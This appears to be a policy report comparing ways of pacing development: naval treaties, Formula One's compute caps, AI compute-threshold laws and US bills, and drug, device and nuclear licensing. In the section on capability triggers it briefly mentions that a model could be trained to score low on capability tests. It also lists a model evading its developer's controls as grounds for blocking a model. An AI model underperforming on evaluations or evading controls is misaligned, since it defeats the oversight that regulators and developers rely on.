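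The negotiators responded by capping more types of ship. In 1930 they allowed the United States and Britain 150,000 tons of destroyers each and Japan 105,500, and allowed all three countries 52,700 tons of submarines each. They also limited each destroyer to 1,850 tons, which prevented a navy from building a larger warship and calling it a destroyer. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* reports that the three countries disagreed about how to define and limit cruisers, the ships they were then competing hardest to build.

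France eventually exceeded its battleship tonnage limit under the Washington treaty. In December 1936, less than three weeks before the treaty expired, it went over by a further 35,000 tons and dismissed British objections. Japan and Italy did not sign the replacement treaty that the remaining powers had negotiated that year.

The caps held back the most expensive class of warship for well over a decade, with little cheating on battleships until near the end. It is much less clear that they slowed the growth of naval power as a whole. Navies shifted some of their effort to cruisers, and governments recovering from a world war might have cut their battleship programmes anyway.

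### Formula One's cap on simulation

Formula One has the closest equivalent to a cap on research compute. Its teams improve their cars largely by testing new shapes in wind tunnels and airflow simulations, and the sport's governing body, the FIA, rations both. A team can still make its car as fast as it can within the technical rules.

The Formula 1 year has six testing periods of about eight weeks each. Under the rules in the FIA's *2026 Formula 1* (2026), the standard allowance for one period is 320 wind-tunnel runs, 80 hours with the wind on, 2,000 new shapes to simulate and 6 million units of computing. Each team's share of that allowance depends on its championship position. The leading team gets 70%, or 224 tunnel runs, and the share rises by five percentage points per place to 115%, or 368 runs, for teams in tenth place or lower. The positions come from the previous year's championship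 for the first three periods and from the current one for the rest.

The FIA measures computing with this formula:

units = processor cores × hours × clock speed in gigahertz

About 1,500 cores running continuously at 3 gigahertz for eight weeks would use up the standard allowance. The formula uses the highest clock speed the processor could reach during the run, and a team may not declare a speed below the manufacturer's standard figure, so it gains nothing by understating the speed of its machines.

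Other rules close off more ways around the cap:

- Each team names one wind tunnel and the computers it will use for simulation, and may not shift the calculations to other machines.
- Work by a contractor or affiliate counts as the team's own.
- A simulation at a different scale, or with a liquid in place of air, still counts if it reveals how air flows over the car.
- Teams report their use within 14 days of the end of each period. They keep time-stamped images of every tunnel run, and a record of every simulated shape for two years, and the FIA arranges independent inspections.
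- A team that goes over a limit loses at least ten times the excess. Five runs too many in one period cost it 50 in the next.

Much of Formula One's system resembles Dean and Larsen's proposal to log and audit every job on an AI company's chips. But Formula One has only about ten teams, all making one kind of product, and it is easier to tell whether a simulation involves a racing car than whether an experiment makes a model more capable.

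The cap still has gaps. It counts only the computing used to solve the airflow equations, not the computing used to prepare a simulation or analyse its results. The rules class machine learning based on those results as analysis, so a team could use it to choose which shapes to give a full simulation, and get more from each of its 2,000. Teams may also refine their simulation methods without using up the allowance, as long as they use the declared computers and either approved shapes or ones they first simulated more than 30 months earlier.

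The FIA responds by adjusting the limits, and its rules commit it to revising those on simulation periodically as methods advance. It has tightened them before. An earlier agreement allowed teams 60 hours of wind a week or 40 teraflops of computing. Autosport's *Formula 1's new aero restrictions for 2014* reported that from 2014 teams had 30 units to divide between the two, with each weekly hour of wind or teraflop counting as one unit. Engine limits tighten automatically, because the basic allowance of test running falls every year until it reaches 410 hours in 2030.

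Two further rules limit time, which is harder to replace. Teams must stop design and development work at their factories for two weeks in summer and nine days from 24 December, so engineers cannot make up for idle computers by working harder. The FIA also barred teams from aerodynamic work on their 2026 cars until January 2025, to limit the lead any one team could build up, according to RaceFans' *F1 teams banned from working on 2026 car designs* (2023).

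Neither the FIA's rules nor these press reports measure how much the caps have slowed the cars' development. Lap times would not show this, because every team is under a cap and changes to the technical rules also make cars faster or slower. The sliding scale allows the slowest teams the most testing, but comparing teams would not isolate the effect of that testing, because a slow team that improves may simply have had more obvious faults to fix.

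## Would rules triggered by a computing threshold slow development?

The threshold laws now in force probably do little to slow development, because they mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report risks. A compute threshold only determines which models or companies a rule covers, so its effect on the pace of development depends on what the rule requires. Several proposals in the US Congress would go further by letting the government block a model, and one would also let it limit how fast capabilities grow.

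### Estimating the compute in a training run

Two numbers give a rough figure for the training compute of a language model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. For each token, the chips do about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

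A developer can also calculate its training compute from its hardware. Suppose a company trains on 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, and gets 40% of that speed in practice. Together the chips do 4 × 10^19 operations a second. They pass the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about three days, and California and New York's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days.

Lawmakers like to use training compute because a developer can calculate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. More compute has also generally produced more capable models, and a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. But compute is only a proxy for danger, and outsiders often have to estimate it. Where companies don't publish their figures, Epoch AI looks for models that score at least as well as the weakest ones known to exceed 10^25 FLOP, and estimates their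 compute. As training methods improve, a good score becomes weaker evidence of a large training run.

### What the laws in force require

| Law | Compute line | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

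Under the EU AI Act, a model above the computing threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the presumption is wrong in its case. Unless the Commission accepts that argument, the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It doesn't need permission to train or release a model. The Commission can later ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses.

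California's law also relies on disclosure. Companies must publish documents on their safety practices and report severe incidents to the state's emergency office, and they may not punish whistleblowers (TechBriefly, 2025). The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation. New York's legislature originally voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the ban and follows California's approach.

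CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes published safety frameworks as an emerging consensus in frontier AI law. A developer can satisfy laws that require them while training at full speed, since its lawyers and safety staff can write the documents while its researchers work. Evaluations might delay a release by days or weeks, but not the company's research. The laws may still make later pacing measures easier to enforce by giving governments information they would otherwise lack.

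### Permission and the power to block

Proposals for stronger rules predate these laws. In 2023 OpenAI called for governments to license powerful models, much as regulators approve medicines and reactors. In 2024 California's legislature passed a weaker version, SB 1047, which covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train. The bill required safeguards and outside audits, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing in part that smaller models might be just as dangerous as the ones it covered.

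The federal government has so far relied on voluntary arrangements. An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). Under a later White House accord, six companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

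Also in June, Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals for testing frontier models. By October it was showing members of Congress a draft bill based on them. Independent evaluators would periodically assess each developer and its models. The developer could pay the evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, and the evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

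Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

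Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, and that the harm figures came from California law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz counters that the government should be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards, because some AI failures cannot be undone. Mowshowitz adds that the government has already done this with Claude Fable 5, but without a proper procedure. Anthropic has said it will revise the draft, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

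The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, used almost the same harm figures but put the government's order first. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the procedure:

1. The Commerce Secretary makes a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk and suspends or restricts the model's development, deployment or internal use for up to 45 days. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
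2. To extend the restriction, the Secretary issues a final order with a written finding. It lasts up to 90 days, and renewal requires a new finding.
3. The developer can demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to court.

Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day. A single order would cause a modest delay. If it stopped all of a leading developer's progress for 90 days, the developer would miss a gain of about 3.5 points on the ECI, based on the recent rate of 14 points a year. The order would not slow its competitors.

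By early December, Congress had three main proposals before it, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists them as Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires approval before an advanced model is released. Both bills rely on independent organisations to check the models.

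The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Unlike the other two bills, the draft would also explicitly authorise both speed limits and input limits. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, could require developers to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what goes into development.

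| Proposal | What it covers | Who decides | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft | Models above 10^25 FLOP that pose an imminent risk | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Release or use |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Models above 10^26 FLOP that pose an imminent risk | The Commerce Secretary, with court review | Development, internal use or deployment |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | A new Commerce Department regulator | Before release |
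| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | CAISI and the Commerce Secretary | Before internal or external deployment, with possible limits on growth |

The stage at which a rule applies affects the pace of development more than the computing threshold does. A licence needed only for release would delay public access but not internal research, whereas a test before internal use would delay both. The SAFE AI Act's growth limits could slow development most, but CAISI would first have to choose a limit and find a way to measure it. Most of the act would also take effect only after 18 months, and at the recent rate the best model would gain another 21 ECI points in that time.

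Commenting on a blueprint for federal testing, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a testing requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with new models. With too few staff, the agency could approve models without adequate testing or leave developers waiting. Such delays would slow development, but for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the models were.

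### Why a fixed line loses its meaning

A computing threshold that covers only frontier models when lawmakers set it will later cover many ordinary ones. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Extrapolating from the trend, Epoch expected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. That averages more than one new model a week over those three years, which would be a heavy load for any agency that had to approve each one.

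The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is lower and covers more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028. The technology investor David Sacks criticizes Anthropic's draft bill, which uses the same threshold, on this basis. In a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicts that it will eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

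Models below a fixed threshold become more capable as training methods improve. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 FLOP about two years from now. Raising the threshold would exempt ordinary models, but also more of these capable ones. The July FRONTIER Act would have let regulators raise its threshold but not lower it.

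Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger model's output, is a quicker way to stay below a threshold. A developer could train a model with 30 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, many of them written by a much larger model. By the formula above, training would take 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, well under both thresholds, even though the larger model was far above them. The European Commission's guidelines reduce this gap by counting the compute a developer uses to generate training data. This rule is harder to apply when another company's model generated the data, because the developer may not know how much compute that took.

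Developers also improve models after pretraining, for example by rewarding correct answers to practice problems. The July FRONTIER Act and California's law count some of this work, but regulators have to decide which later changes belong to the same model. Neither counts the compute a finished model uses to answer questions. If a company lets a model work on each problem 100 times as long, the model can solve harder problems while its official training compute stays the same.

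A newer model can be more capable than an older one but still be further from reaching a computing threshold. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had used less training compute than the weaker GPT-4.5, because the company had focused more on the later stages of training.

No published count shows developers deliberately keeping models just under either threshold, but the available data probably wouldn't reveal it. Epoch AI covers only publicly announced models, and its estimates for secretive developers are too rough to distinguish a model at 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP from one at 1.1 × 10^26. Developers at the frontier also have little reason to stay under a threshold, because writing reports is a much smaller burden than giving up a better model. They would have more reason to if they needed a licence that took months to obtain.

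### French companies with 49 employees

French labour law provides better evidence of how businesses respond to a legal threshold. Many obligations begin when a company reaches 50 employees, including a works council with a budget and a formal plan for large redundancies, so hiring the fiftieth worker brings several new costs at once.

*Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) examined French companies between 1995 and 2007 and found a cluster just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50. It fitted a model in which better-run companies would normally grow larger, and used the size of the distortion to estimate that the rules that apply from 50 employees cost the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. Some productive companies stayed small to avoid this cost, and larger ones paid it. The estimated loss to the economy was 3.4% of GDP,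 or 1.3% if wages could fall freely to absorb the cost.

Some companies in the cluster were evading the rules by underreporting their size. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) compared different official records and found that many companies reporting 49 employees had more. A regulator that relied on AI companies' own compute figures would have the same problem.

Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, examined whether the 50-employee threshold also affected invention. The share of companies filing patents dropped among those just below the threshold. Companies normally invent more when demand grows in their export markets, but those just below the threshold responded much less. A successful invention would have made them grow past it and take on the new obligations.

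In their model, total innovation falls by between 5% and 6%, mostly because companies put less effort into research. This estimate depends on the model's account of how research leads to growth, so it is less certain than the drop near the 50-employee threshold, which appears directly in the data. The loss was concentrated in minor improvements. Radical inventions hardly declined, presumably because a company that expects to grow far past 50 employees gains little by stopping at 49.

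For AI, this suggests that a compute threshold would discourage followers more than leaders. A company planning a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP could trim it to stay under California's threshold of 10^26, but one planning 10^27 would have to cut its compute by 90%. Such a rule could reduce the number of competitors while barely slowing the most capable models. Having fewer competitors might in time weaken the pressure to race, but it would also help the leading companies.

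A 5% loss would slow frontier development only slightly, even if it did apply there. If AI progress had been 5% slower over the past year, the highest ECI score would have risen by 13.3 points instead of 14.

### Triggers based on capability or spending

Lawmakers could let the computing threshold rise with the largest training run so far, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's computation. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, few enough for an agency to examine each one. But a developer planning a run could not be sure whether the rule would cover it, because a rival's larger run, which might still be secret, could raise the threshold.

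A rule triggered by a model's capabilities would address the danger more directly than a computing threshold, and would catch distilled or efficient models that the threshold misses. The EU AI Act partly does this by letting the Commission designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. But capabilities can't be measured before a model is trained, so this kind of rule can't control the start of a training run. Developers could also dispute the choice of tests or train a model to score low on them. Regulators could combine the two approaches by using compute to decide which models get tested, and the results to decide what happens next.

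The July FRONTIER Act added spending as a second condition. Its middle tier covered developers with more than $50 million in revenue that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. The top tier covered developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, and only they had to hire an outside organisation to assess them continuously. The sponsors' case, published by Rep. Obernolte's office, is that this approach lets smaller innovators spend their time on new technology instead of paperwork.

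Spending shows how much research a company can do better than a single training run does, because it includes experiments and staff. A spending threshold is also harder to avoid by splitting the work among subsidiaries, since the act counted affiliates together. But a developer that copied others' methods could reach a dangerous capability on a much smaller budget. Because of the revenue condition, a well-funded laboratory that sold nothing would also have stayed out of both upper tiers however much it spent, even if it was using its models to build more capable ones.

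## What did prior approval do to medicines and nuclear power?

Companies need government permission to sell a new medicine or run a nuclear reactor, so people who want licences for AI often cite both. The United States tightened its rules on medicines in 1962 and on reactors during the 1970s, and economists have argued about the effects ever since. The stricter drug law seems to have roughly halved the number of new medicines companies produced per dollar of research. US reactors came to take more than three times as long to build, but high interest rates, weak electricity demand and poor management probably contributed as well as regulation.

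### What the 1962 drug law required

From 1938, a company that wanted to sell a new drug in the United States had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that the drug was safe. If the FDA did not reject the application within 60 days, the company could start selling it. The law put almost no limits on testing the drug on patients.

That gap mattered with thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe deformities in babies. An FDA doctor, Frances Kelsey, kept it off the US market because its safety tests were inadequate. But Seidman recounts in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that more than 2.5 million "experimental" tablets had already gone to 1,200 American doctors. About 20,000 patients took the drug, and ten babies were born with deformities.

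Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962, which made four main changes:

- A company had to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug worked, as well as that it was safe.
- Before testing a drug on people, it had to send the FDA the results of animal tests and a plan for the human ones.
- The FDA gained control over advertising claims.
- A drug no longer won approval automatically if the FDA had not acted within 60 days.

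The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for a drug it launched in 1958, and about 72,000 pages for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968. The FDA's average approval time rose from about 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967, according to rough data in Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas's *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. The share of drugs entering human trials that reached the market fell from about one in three in the 1950s to fewer than one in ten by the early 1970s.

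The rule on human testing affected development itself, whereas the 1938 law had mainly controlled sales.

### Peltzman's estimate and the objections

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the law's effect in 1973. He assumed that companies introduce more drugs when demand grows, for example when doctors write more prescriptions. He fitted this relationship to data from 1948 to 1962, used it to predict the number of new drugs after 1962, and counted any shortfall as the effect of the law.

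Companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient nobody had sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman attributed the whole fall to the amendments. He estimated that consumers saved about $100 million a year on drugs that did not work, but lost $300–400 million because they had fewer new drugs and less information about them, and another $50 million because competition was weaker.

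At Senate hearings in 1973, the FDA objected that the decline in new drugs had begun before the law. Averages over several years can hide an earlier decline. Companies introduced an average of 44 new drugs a year in 1959–62 and 17 in 1963–66, which looks like a sudden drop even if much of the fall came before the end of 1962. Peltzman knew about the earlier decline and had allowed for changes in demand, but his method would still count a decline with some other cause as an effect of the law.

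The FDA also argued that companies were still developing important drugs at the old rate, so patients had lost little. Peltzman replied that any list of important drugs is subjective, and that an unpublished version of the FDA's own list showed a significant change. Expert panels judged fewer than 10% of new drugs ineffective both before and after 1962, so the law can't have worked mainly by removing ineffective ones.

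New drugs' share of sales also fell. Drugs introduced between 1957 and 1961 accounted for 20% of US prescription drug sales at the end of that period, while those introduced between 1967 and 1971 accounted for only 5.5%. However, the average new drug sold better after the law, which suggests that some of the missing drugs were minor.

A more serious objection is that several other things changed at about the same time. Thalidomide made doctors and companies more cautious, and might have done so without any new law. Researchers may have used up the easier discoveries in the 1950s. Advances in safety science also made testing more expensive, and companies had their own reasons to adopt the new tests.

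### Britain as a comparison

Grabowski and colleagues tried to separate these causes by comparing the United States with Britain. Thalidomide affected Britain directly, and British companies worked from the same science as American ones. Britain began to review the safety of new drugs before sale in 1963 but did not require formal proof that they worked until 1971. The table shows how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced per dollar of research, with 1966–70 set at 100.

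| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 594 | 283 |
| 1962–66 | 138 | 160 |
| 1966–70 | 100 | 100 |
| 1970–74 | 74 | 42 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, research productivity fell to about a sixth of its earlier level in the United States and to about a third in Britain. Had the American figure fallen only as much as the British one, it would have been about twice as high in the late 1960s. Grabowski and colleagues also fitted this equation to US data from 1954 to 1974:

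log(N/E) = −0.49 − 0.85D − 0.10T₁ − 0.15T₂

N is the number of new drugs and E is research spending about five years earlier. D is 0 before the law and 1 afterwards. T₁ counts the years up to 1960 and T₂ the years since. The 0.15 is the yearly rate of decline in Britain. The coefficient −0.85 means the law multiplied the research cost of each new drug by e^0.85, or about 2.3. With the FDA's approval time in place of D, the factor was 1.86.

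These figures could be too low, because US rules may also have reduced the productivity of British companies, which wanted to sell in America too. The comparison also has only two years of British data from before 1962, so an unusually good pair of years for either country would distort it. The study still gives a better estimate than Peltzman's. It implies that new drugs would have become scarcer even without the law, and that the law made the decline much steeper.

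Some activity also moved abroad. Before 1962, American companies launched most of their discoveries at home first. Afterwards, they launched a steadily rising share first, or only, in Britain. By the 1970s they were also doing considerably more of their research in other countries. But they could not avoid the FDA by testing abroad, because it generally did not accept foreign trials as proof and required companies to repeat them in the United States.

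The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the drugs available in the United States and Britain and concluded that American patients had lost more from the delays than they had gained in safety. According to Seidman, the FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972 because one official with the power to block them distrusted drug companies. Americans went without drugs such as practolol and oxprenolol, which could help some heart patients with asthma. But the delay also spared Americans the harm from practolol, which turned out to damage some patients' eyes. Its maker withdrew it from general use in Britain in the mid-1970s.

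### Faster review after 1992

In 1992 Congress sped up drug review without lowering the standard of proof. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act let the FDA charge companies fees, hire more reviewers with the money and commit to deadlines. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2002), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the staff reviewing drugs grew from about 1,300 to 2,300. The median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. But the median for standard drugs with entirely new ingredients rose from about 13 months to 20 after 1998.

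The number of staff seems to have mattered more than the source of their funding. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003), in *Approval Times for New Drugs*, examined 843 applications and found that every 100 additional FDA staff shortened review by 3.3 months. This rate cannot hold indefinitely, since another 1,000 staff would cut 33 months from a 27-month review. But the finding supports the earlier worry about an understaffed AI regulator.

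Faster review brought finished drugs to patients sooner and, to a lesser extent, encouraged research. *FDA New Drug Approval Times, Prescription Drug User Fees, and R&D Spending* estimates that a 10% cut in approval time raises companies' research spending by 1.7%. At that rate, the fall in approval time from 27 months to 14 would raise spending by roughly 10%. Chorniy, Bailey and colleagues (2019), in *Regulatory Review Time and Pharmaceutical R&D*, found that every three extra months of review in a disease category was associated with about one fewer drug in development. This may be partly because diseases that are hard to treat can both slow the FDA's review and discourage companies.

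The think tank ITIF, in *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025), credits the fees with about two-thirds of a ten-month fall in approval times. It also reports that 68% of the novel drugs the FDA approved in 2024 reached the United States before any other country. This largely reverses the pattern after 1962, when companies launched more of their drugs abroad first. High American drug prices are another reason to launch in the United States first.

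Evidence on safety is less clear. GAO found that the share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose only from 3.10% in the eight years before the law to 3.47% in the eight years after it. Comparing shorter periods gives a much larger increase, from 1.56% for drugs approved in 1993–96 to 5.34% for those approved in 1997–2000. The FDA objected that there were too few withdrawals to support such a comparison.

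Deadlines may have caused problems too. Claims Journal (2008) reported that a team led by Daniel Carpenter of Harvard found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were 5.5 times as likely to be withdrawn. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding is right, an AI regulator should get more reviewers as well as a deadline, since a deadline alone can push it to approve models it has not finished checking.

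Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most about 56,000.

The harm from one drug could reverse that result. Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx from 1999 to 2004, then withdrew it because it caused heart attacks. The reports that patients and doctors sent to the FDA implied 1,349 deaths. David Graham and colleagues instead used the records of a Californian health plan, and estimated that Vioxx caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks. If 44% of these were fatal and each death took away 16.2 years of life, Vioxx caused the loss of 627,000 to 998,000 life-years, far more than the whole estimated gain from faster review.

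It is unclear whether a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market, but the calculation shows why an average can mislead when judging a policy meant to prevent rare disasters. Delay can be just as harmful when a drug is urgently needed. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits".

### What happened when medical devices got lighter rules

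The FDA puts medical devices into three classes. Makers of Class III devices, which carry the highest risk, generally need clinical evidence. For Class II, companies usually only have to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and for Class I they mostly just register their factories.

*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first company in a new category of high-risk device spent roughly 28 months in review, 7.2 months (34%) longer than the companies that followed. The delay added at least 7% to the total cost of bringing such a device to market, and small companies were less likely to go first.

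Stern found that a device's novelty had little to do with its review time, but that reviews were much shorter once the FDA had published objective guidelines. The earlier French evidence suggested that a fixed threshold holds back followers more than leaders. A licence can hold back the leader more if the regulator works out its tests while the first applicant waits. An AI regulator that published its tests in advance would reduce this disadvantage for the leader, but would also slow frontier AI somewhat less.

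*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) examined what happened when the FDA moved established devices to less strictly regulated classes. It compared each type of device with similar ones that stayed in the same class, and found no sign that the two groups had been following different trends before the change. This is stronger evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison.

After 12 types of medical device moved from Class III to the more lightly regulated Class II, patents and new submissions to the FDA for those types rose by at least 140%. Submissions jumped at once, partly because the stricter rules had held back finished products that were not worth the cost of approval. Patents rose gradually over the following years, which suggests that the lighter rules also led to new research. The largest increases came from companies with the least experience of the FDA.

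Serious injuries did not rise consistently after these changes, although one comparison suggested more hospitalisations. Hospitalisations fell by 61–71% for the mostly simpler devices that moved from Class II to Class I. Rogers attributes this fall mainly to manufacturers losing a legal defence against injured patients, which gave them, especially the large companies, a stronger reason to invest in safety.

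These results apply to technologies that regulators already understood. Rogers estimates that moving a device from Class III to Class II makes it safer only if it has existed for more than about 30 years. Frontier AI models reach the market within months of training, with abilities nobody has measured before. The study therefore supports relaxing the rules for older AI models sooner than for new ones.

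### Two permits for each reactor

For most of the period when utilities built America's reactors, they needed one permit to start building and another to start running. The regulator was the Atomic Energy Commission until 1975 and has been the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) since then. The process went like this:

1. The utility submitted a preliminary design and safety analysis. The regulator's staff and a committee of outside experts reviewed them, and a licensing board held a public hearing before the regulator issued a construction permit.
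2. During construction, inspectors checked the work. The regulator could also demand changes when it adopted a new rule or discovered a hazard at another plant.
3. As the plant neared completion, the utility submitted its final safety analysis and applied for an operating licence. Opponents could request a second hearing.

A utility therefore spent most of the money before it knew whether it could run the plant. The worst case was Shoreham, on Long Island, which cost about $6 billion and never ran commercially because state and local officials refused to take part in an evacuation plan.

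Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that US reactors completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, while by the late 1970s the same types routinely took 150 to 200. Inflation-adjusted construction costs rose from roughly $1,000 to nearly $11,000 per kilowatt of capacity. The version of the paper from the think tank AEI compares 91 American reactors with 66 French ones and shows a much smaller rise in France.

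Those are overnight costs, meaning what a plant would cost if the builder could finish it in one night and pay no interest. Interest makes delay far more expensive. If a utility borrows steadily over N years at an interest rate r, the final cost is

final cost = overnight cost × (e^(rN) − 1) / (rN)

The table applies this to an invented plant with an overnight cost of $1 billion.

| Building time | Final cost at 5% interest | Final cost at 10% interest |
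|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $1.14 billion | $1.30 billion |
| 14 years | $1.45 billion | $2.18 billion |

Compared with five years of building at 5% interest, the longer building time alone adds $0.31 billion, the higher interest rate alone adds $0.16 billion, and the two together add more than $1 billion. Economists struggle to say what share of the total was due to regulation partly because each month of regulatory delay cost more when interest rates were high.

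### How much of the delay came from regulation?

The main evidence against regulation is what happened after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down in March 1979. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then imposed many new requirements, including on plants already under construction. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* says that construction delays increased dramatically and costs soared for the plants then being built, about a third of the US fleet.

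But this group of plants was bound to look slow, because a reactor begun in 1970 was included only if it was still under construction nine years later, in 1979. The plants also faced some of the highest interest rates in modern American history, with banks' prime lending rate passing 20% in 1980.

The boom had ended before the accident, too. Electricity use grew by about 7% a year until 1973 and by less than half that rate for the rest of the decade. Utilities that had ordered reactors for the old rate of growth no longer needed them. They had cancelled about 40 by the time of the accident, and eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Some also slowed construction on purpose to put off spending, so weak demand caused part of the increase in building times.

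Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, dates the change even earlier. In the seven countries examined, costs went from falling to rising in the late 1960s and the 1970s. That rules out Three Mile Island as the original cause, but regulation could still be the cause because it had been getting stricter for years. For example, a 1971 court ruling forced the Atomic Energy Commission to carry out much fuller environmental reviews.

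Management made a large difference under the same rules. Florida Power & Light built its St Lucie 2 reactor in about six years, from 1977 to 1983, while other utilities took twice as long. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, caused more than half of the increase in the cost of American plants between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that increase. The study's cost categories do not fully separate regulation from management, because a new rule can leave workers waiting while engineers redesign a part.

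A later reform, in 1989, let utilities apply for a single licence covering both construction and operation, which settled most safety questions before building began. Georgia Power received such licences for two new reactors at Vogtle in 2012, but the reactors opened about seven years late, in 2023 and 2024, at more than twice the original budget. The builders had started with an incomplete design, and their main contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017. Removing a permit did not solve those problems, although the NRC's rules on design changes during construction still caused some delay.

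International comparisons also suggest that rising costs are not inevitable. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose much less in most of these countries than in the United States, and in some they fell at times. China, Japan and South Korea have all built reactors faster than the global median since 1990. These three countries also license their reactors, so a licence requirement alone doesn't explain American delays.

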